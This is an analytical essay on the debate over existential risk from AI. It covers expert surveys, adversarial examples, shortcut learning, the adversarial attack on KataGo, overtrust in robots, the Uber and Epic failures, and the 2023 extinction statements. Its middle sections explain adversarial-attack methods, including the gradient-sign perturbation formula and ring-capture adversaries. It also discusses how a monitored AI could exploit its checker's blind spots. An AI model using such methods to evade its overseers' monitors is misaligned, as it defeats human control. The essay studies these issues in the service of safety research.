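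Bundy thought such errors endangered individuals but not humanity, with one exception, the Strategic Defense Initiative that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect Soviet missiles, and X-ray lasers would destroy them before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to act, too little time for a person to approve the decision. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who warned that a false alarm would probably trigger the nuclear war the system was supposed to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off missile warning systems, but a person had been there to stop any retaliation. British defence scientists who met Bundy's group admitted they agreed, and the United States later replaced the plan with a less ambitious one.

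This is a large concession. The missile shield could be dangerous simply because people trusted it with weapons, even though it had no goals of its own and almost no intelligence. Over-trust can therefore create a catastrophic risk, and possibly an existential one, depending on the effects of a nuclear war. The remedy is simpler than Bostrom's, because a government can refuse to connect such a machine to its weapons without solving the control problem. Leaving the final decision to a person is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because pilots in the NASA-supported experiments readily shut down an engine in response to a false message.

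### Extrapolating from faster chips

In the same issue of *Communications of the ACM*, Dubhashi and Lappin criticized the reasoning of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who expected superintelligence because computer chips were improving exponentially. This trend, known as Moore's Law, describes hardware and must eventually reach physical limits. Dubhashi and Lappin saw no similar trend in AI, where progress came in irregular bursts. Most recent successes were in specialized tasks such as recognizing images and had required many human-labelled examples, and none of the programs was redesigning itself.

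They were equally doubtful about copying the brain. By 2006 biologists had mapped essentially all the connections in a nematode worm's nervous system, but still understood little about how its simple brain worked.

Dubhashi and Lappin's argument is effective against anyone who thinks faster chips are enough for superintelligence. But they also credited recent advances in AI largely to greater processing power and more data, so hardware growth was clearly relevant. Their argument is weaker against Bostrom, who did not rest his case on Moore's Law. They called his paperclip argument more subtle and objected that his book barely engaged with existing technology. That objection is a reason for caution about his predictions, but it does not identify a false premise.

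Dubhashi and Lappin's best point was about policy. They argued that the case for existential risk relied mostly on "mere logical possibility", while a government needs an estimate of the risk and an understanding of how it arises. Scientists could provide both for climate change and gene editing, but neither for superintelligence. A proponent can accept this and still reply that an unknown probability isn't necessarily low. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that the probability was difficult to estimate, but then called it exceedingly small for the foreseeable future.

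They worried more about jobs, citing reports that automation could eliminate up to half of them in some Western economies within a few decades. That forecast was also speculative. Machines that could do so much of the work of accountants, doctors and lawyers would not be very narrow, unless many specialized systems divided the work, as Bundy expected.

### Whether intelligence brings good values with it

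Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a deeper version of Bundy's objection. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) blamed the fear on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". She explained this more fully to the podcaster Jeremie Harris in *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021), describing a standard scenario in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve climate change and it decides to kill everyone. Mitchell thought it made no sense to call a machine superintelligent if it did not grasp that people value human life.

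Mitchell rejected Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Human intelligence develops through social life, as children learn to understand other people's goals and motives. She suspected that a machine would need a similar upbringing to become generally intelligent, and that it would absorb values along the way. Harris objected that Hitler had grown up among people too. Mitchell answered that even sociopaths have emotions and social lives, and that current machines have neither. She allowed that a badly raised superintelligence could pose an existential risk, but a very distant one.

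Russell gave the proponents' answer in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. A machine may know that its plan will cause problems for people, but if its objective leaves those problems out, it has no reason to avoid them. A self-driving car, for example, does not start refusing certain addresses when it becomes a better driver. Understanding a value is therefore different from acting on it. Mitchell would reply that the two develop together, which is a claim about how minds form. Russell's example does not refute that claim, because a car's navigation system is not generally intelligent.

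Harris suggested that the danger lay in subtler side effects, and Mitchell agreed that this was a good counter-argument. She compared it to Bitcoin, whose inventors may not have foreseen how much its use would harm the environment. She still worried more about unintelligent machines that people allow to act autonomously. She also worried about excessive trust, citing a committee, whose members included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that believed reliable autonomous weapons were almost ready.

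### When to start work on a distant risk

The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the right time to start working on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading because companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He considered it more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

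Distance in time alone is therefore a poor reason for inaction. But the asteroid comparison is imperfect, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and engineers know roughly what they would have to deflect, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how a superintelligent system would work. Research on controlling one might have turned out to be useless. Russell answered that the flaw already existed, since engineers were building systems to pursue fixed objectives that people could not specify completely.

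### The dispute over expert surveys

Both sides claimed that most experts agreed with them. Bostrom's evidence was a questionnaire that he and Müller sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and what the long-run effect on humanity would be.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
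|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The average probability of catastrophe across all the groups was 18%, but about two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. The two groups made up mostly of technical researchers gave much lower figures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away. They said they aimed to measure opinion, not to make reliable predictions.

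Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled AAAI fellows in 2016. His only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 of 193 fellows answered. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

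Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had not asked about threats. A person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be very worried about it. They also pointed out that the two surveys agreed about timing, and that Bostrom had explicitly declined to argue that a breakthrough was near.

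Dafoe and Russell were right about what Etzioni's survey could show, but they used the other survey less carefully. They reported that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those authors replied, and the milder category, "on balance bad", falls well short of extinction. Dafoe and Russell also joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, but respondents who picked a date when asked "when" did not say that it was certain to happen.

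In his printed response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about risk should rest on data. He had already told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years. By then, he and Russell disagreed mostly about urgency.

Grace and colleagues asked about importance and urgency separately. Their respondents read an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and 70% thought it pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

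Those judgements about urgency were only as reliable as the forecasts behind them. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when AI would outperform people at every task, and those researchers gave it an even chance of happening within 45 years. Others, asked the logically similar question of when machines could do every job, gave 122 years. The survey's median estimate for when AI could routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 43 years, but AI was proving famous conjectures within about ten.

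## Failures in the laboratory, on the road and in hospitals, 2013 to 2025

The expert surveys asked when machines would outperform people. From 2013 onwards, researchers found that a machine could outperform people on average and still fail at things almost anyone can do. Others found that people kept following a machine they had just seen fail. By 2021 there was evidence of both problems outside the laboratory, on an Arizona road and in a Michigan hospital.

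### How an accurate network can be fragile

An image-recognition network receives a picture as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the results, repeats this through many layers and produces a score for each possible label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network choose a wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried, and it was usually very hard to see. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a series of different pictures as ostriches after such changes. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples.

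Random noise has a much weaker effect than adversarial changes. One network for reading handwritten digits misread every adversarially altered digit when the average change was 0.058, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures, so an attacker could prepare them on one network and use them against another.

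Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was simple addition. Their recipe for altering a picture is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights and J measures the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, and ε sets the size of the step. The result, η, moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the error.

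A very simple network might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results, and label the picture "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. If the picture has 10,000 pixels, the weights have an average size of 0.02, and the total is 1.5, the label is "cat". Changing one pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white, shifts the total by only about 0.0002. But if all 10,000 pixels change by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the total, the shifts add up to 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2, the total falls to −0.5, and the label becomes "dog". If the changes go in random directions, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.02.

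The method also worked on real networks, which are more complicated. One network misread 89.4% of digits that had been noticeably altered but were still readable, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both normal and altered digits, the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Their explanation did not settle the matter, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists a decade of further attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

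Networks also fail without anyone constructing an adversarial example, when they learn a rule that happens to work on the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions.

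The usual test cannot show which rule a network has learned, because engineers set aside a random part of their data for it, and any coincidence in the training data turns up there too. A rule based on shape would have passed, but so would a rule based on position or one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More data may not help either. If most photographs of cows show grass, most of another million probably will too, and networks that recognized cows in fields have failed to recognize them on beaches. Animals also take shortcuts. Researchers discovered that rats were finding their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they had seemed to be using colours that their eyes can barely distinguish.

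Shortcuts matter more when networks read X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

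Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital as a clue, and the researchers tested whether it did by varying the mix of patients. When the two hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from those hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network did better on their X-rays but not on Indiana's. The size of the drop in the original comparison is uncertain because the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

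DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their networks for detecting covid-19 in X-rays lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals.

Engineers can sometimes remove a shortcut they know about. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang that filtered information about the hospital out of a network's processing of tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review warns that such filtering can also remove real medical differences between groups of patients. The filtering also works only on shortcuts somebody has thought to look for.

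### How a weak player beat the best Go program

The board game Go offered a good test of whether more capable networks would stop making such mistakes. By 2022 the best programs were far stronger than any person, and they had learned by playing against themselves, which ought to expose their weaknesses.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to enclose territory and capturing stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies. It did not need to be good at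 Go in general, because it only had to beat one opponent.

The first adversary exploited a loophole by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule. They then trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It placed a group of stones that KataGo surrounded with a large ring. The adversary then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo had many chances to save its stones but did not take them.

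The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Although it beats KataGo, the adversary loses to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

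KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Anyone relying on that figure would have had no useful warning. This is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other people have since beaten several leading programs in the same way. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did.

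KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

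The first defence was KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's kind of network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that this reliance on small neighbourhoods might cause the blind spot. The figures below are for programs that examined 65,536 positions per move.

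| Defence | Share of games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The vision-transformer program was much weaker than KataGo when both searched equally far, but with enough search it played about as well as the strongest professionals. It won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website. Its defeats suggest that KataGo's kind of network was not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training instead, since a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that thinks differently.

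The first two defences did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the program from the second defence in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. The researchers' summary, *Adversarial policies in Go*, adds that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy. However, the defence did not carry over to the next attack. Most of the new attacks used rings that differed in ways a person would hardly notice. A novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation, but KataGo had trained on many examples and still did not learn the general pattern. Another attack did not involve rings and induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

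A later design by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two kinds of network and reduced the attack's success from about 70% to 24%. However, they used only positions from 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against their program, which is the test that the other defences failed. The KataGo project announced stronger networks on its website in March and April 2026, about two years after the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so Tseng and colleagues' study does not show how vulnerable the current program is.

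Beating KataGo with ordinary play remains extremely difficult. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but with a two-stone head start. Before the match, Shin said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Pelrine had given an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won.

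Critics of the extinction argument can use this result to show that great capability does not make a system reliable. But Stuart Russell, a leading proponent of the argument, co-wrote the paper, and the result also gives proponents reason for concern, because many plans for controlling advanced AI use one AI system to check another. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean, who both worked on the Go research, argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, that the system being checked could learn to exploit its checker's blind spots. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because people might find a weakness in a dangerous superhuman system. However, the researchers found KataGo's weakness by training against a fixed copy that could not adapt, and they might not be able to do that with a hostile system.

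### People who followed a faulty robot

Brittle systems would do less harm if people stopped relying on them after seeing them fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people do. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first entered the wrong room and drove in circles.

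While the volunteer completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had entered the building through a different door, which had exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

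The researchers tested other failures on smaller groups. Volunteers who were told that the robot had broken down also followed it. When the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, most volunteers did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the dark room.

A hidden researcher controlled the robot and staged its failures, so the experiment is evidence only about people. In the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, so following it was not foolish, and some volunteers may have assumed that the organizers would not put them in danger. It is more telling that the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference to whether people followed it. In the group's previous simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The researchers suggest that under time pressure the robot became an authority figure.

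### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

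| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other", then chose "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognized the danger of a collision, but a built-in delay held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

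The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, and it hit her at about 39. A car can stop from 44 miles per hour in roughly three seconds of hard braking, so the sensors had given enough warning. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which any human driver would expect.

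Uber's engineers had deliberately added a one-second delay before any emergency action, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. They had also turned off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. This left the operator as the main protection against a mistake by the software.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The safety board said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about "automation complacency", the loss of alertness that comes from watching a machine that seldom fails. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely reviewed video from inside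 the cars.

The software and the operator failed separately, but Uber's decisions made the combination deadly. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that even motivated people can't keep up this kind of monitoring for long. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

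Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they receive antibiotics early. Epic, which supplies electronic medical records, developed a model that uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but there was little independent evidence of the model's performance.

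Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but caught only 843 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. About seven of every eight flagged stays did not involve sepsis.

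Catching a case helps only if doctors have not already acted. The model correctly flagged just 183 patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

A later study at the same university suggests that the model may have partly relied on signs in the records that doctors already suspected an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from a patient's whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection.

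These are failures of the model. Wong and colleagues did not measure how doctors responded to its alarms, so their study is not evidence of automation bias. Hospitals had over-trusted the model earlier, when they installed it without an independent test. Doctors may well have trusted it too little, ignoring correct alarms because so many were false. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model to their own patients before using it. In 2022 the company released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first.

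### Whether the benefits outweigh the failures

These cases do not show that people would be safer without the machines. Human drivers also kill people, and doctors working without software also miss sepsis. A fair comparison has to count the harm on both sides, and by current figures driverless cars do less harm than human drivers.

Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody behind the wheel. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crash rates up to January 2025 with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own figures up to September 2025, covering 127 million miles, put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91%.

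Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the figures for human drivers depend on estimates of unreported crashes, but under-reporting is unlikely to explain differences this large. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because American roads have about 1.3 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, and human drivers would cause only one or two over the distance Waymo had covered. Waymo's results are also weak evidence about cars that need a person to supervise them. A Waymo car has no operator who might stop paying attention, and operator inattention was half of the problem in Tempe.

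A good average can also hide strange failures. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they can share a flaw. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses.

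Even so, a city can reasonably accept such failures if the cars prevent many more injuries than they cause, since engineers can study each crash and correct the software. This reasoning does not apply to existential risk, because nobody could learn from the first failure. It also depends on somebody having measured the benefit, which Waymo has done for its cars but most of Epic's customers had not done for their alarm.

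Other sepsis alarms have looked better. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, followed patients at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before treatment, those whose alarm was confirmed by a doctor or nurse within three hours had a death rate about 19% lower than the others, after adjustment for differences between patients. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to prompt or slow responses, so some of the difference may be because some patients were easier to diagnose or some staff were less busy.

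## The 2023 extinction statement and three arguments against it

The dispute about extinction stayed mostly among specialists from the expert surveys of 2016 and 2017 until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the spring of 2023, proponents published two open statements that drew worldwide attention, and critics replied mainly in magazines and interviews. Swoboda and colleagues later restated three of the critics' most common arguments as premises and conclusions and tested each one. The same three arguments came up again in the debates of September 2026.

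### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The first statement was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it in March, and it eventually received more than 31,000 signatures.

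Much of the letter concerned dangers that critics also cared about. It mentioned propaganda and lost jobs before it mentioned machines that might replace people. It proposed outside audits, legal liability for harm, and watermarks to help people tell real images and text from synthetic ones. It also cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of language models. In a reply on the website of the research institute DAIR (2023), the researchers who wrote that paper agreed with several of the proposals but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. One of them, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), told a reporter that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

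No laboratory joined the pause, and the six months had passed by September, when MIT Technology Review published *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023).

The second statement, on 30 May, was a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories that day at more than 350.

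The sentence was short enough for people with very different views to sign. It gave no date or probability, and left open whether the danger came from misaligned systems or from people who misuse them. The press release said present harms also needed attention, but the sentence mentioned none.

A reply the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they did, it argued, the companies among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the danger is immediate, but a signatory could answer that the danger comes from later systems and that research on controlling them has to start early.

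### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, debated Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, before an audience. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Von Wendt (2023), who openly sided with them, gives a detailed account in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

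Tegmark argued that nobody could assume superintelligence would be safe or impossible, so caution was the sensible response to uncertainty. Bengio had long thought superintelligence was far off, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind, and he now thought it might be 5 to 20 years away.

LeCun agreed that superintelligence was possible but said important elements were still missing. He denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, expected engineers to make such systems docile, and argued that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous one without knowing how to control it. He also argued that if malicious people used AI, good people would have better AI to stop them. Mitchell argued instead that AI would remain below human ability for a long time and had no will of its own, and that talk of extinction distracted from real harms.

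LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about whether superintelligence was coming, but their joint case is still consistent. They were relying on different safeguards, in the terms that Cappelen and colleagues later used. A listener unsure about both safeguards could still think extinction unlikely, because both would have to fail. Mitchell's safeguard has since weakened because AI systems have overtaken most people at mathematics and programming.

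Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. Early figures showed 61% support, but the official result was 64% in favor and 36% opposed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for the critics.

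The result shows very little about whose arguments were better. The number of people who replied by email is unknown, and a three-point difference could easily come from who bothered to vote. Three points is also the net change, and many more people may have switched in opposite directions. It therefore doesn't support Munk Debates' claim, made in a notice, that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions.

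### The distraction argument

Mitchell's complaint about attention is the most popular of the three arguments. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
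2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to check the paper's factual claims, though readers can judge its logic for themselves. The researchers also reconstructed the premises without attributing them to any particular critic, so a critic may be able to defend a better version.

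Their main objection to the first premise is that other causes explain the same events. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives also influenced policy, usually by playing risks down. Politicians also addressed present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

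The second premise is that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another, but some measures address both. An article in Time gives the example of independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a system that was escaping human control. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. But they conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

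Critics can fairly reply that the topics a law mentions do not show where it imposes the strongest duties. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, points out that Biden's order mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. Britain likewise set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. But the distraction argument requires that the rules on discrimination would have been stronger if nobody had talked about extinction, and O'Sullivan does not show this. Newsom's veto is also ambiguous, because the catastrophic-risk bill failed but still took up legislators' time.

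Distraction could also happen without anyone intending it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a society that defines AI safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Research on present harms would automatically get lower priority, and experts on those harms would have no place in official discussions of AI safety. This mechanism is more plausible than a plot by executives, and researchers could test it by checking which projects safety institutes fund and whom they consult.

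*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the most careful version of the argument from finite attention. Governments pass only so many laws each year, and academics can study only so many problems. Some rules could also conflict. For example, limiting the public release of AI models might make sense to someone worried about a system escaping control, but it could make AI less transparent and help large companies keep their monopolies. Richards and colleagues objected to making extinction risk a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not want research on it to stop.

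They also claimed that prioritizing extinction may hinder work on known harms, but that prioritizing known harms would not hinder work on extinction. Finite attention alone cannot support this claim, because an hour a legislator spends on facial recognition is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. The claim also requires the assumption that work on present harms reduces the danger of extinction.

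Richards and colleagues compared the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero is enough for it to outweigh everything else. The comparison works against anyone who reasons that way, but Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% would justify concern even if extinction were only finitely bad. The dispute over distraction is therefore largely about probability, since extinction deserves priority by ordinary standards if the probability is really that high, and probably does not if it is one in a billion.

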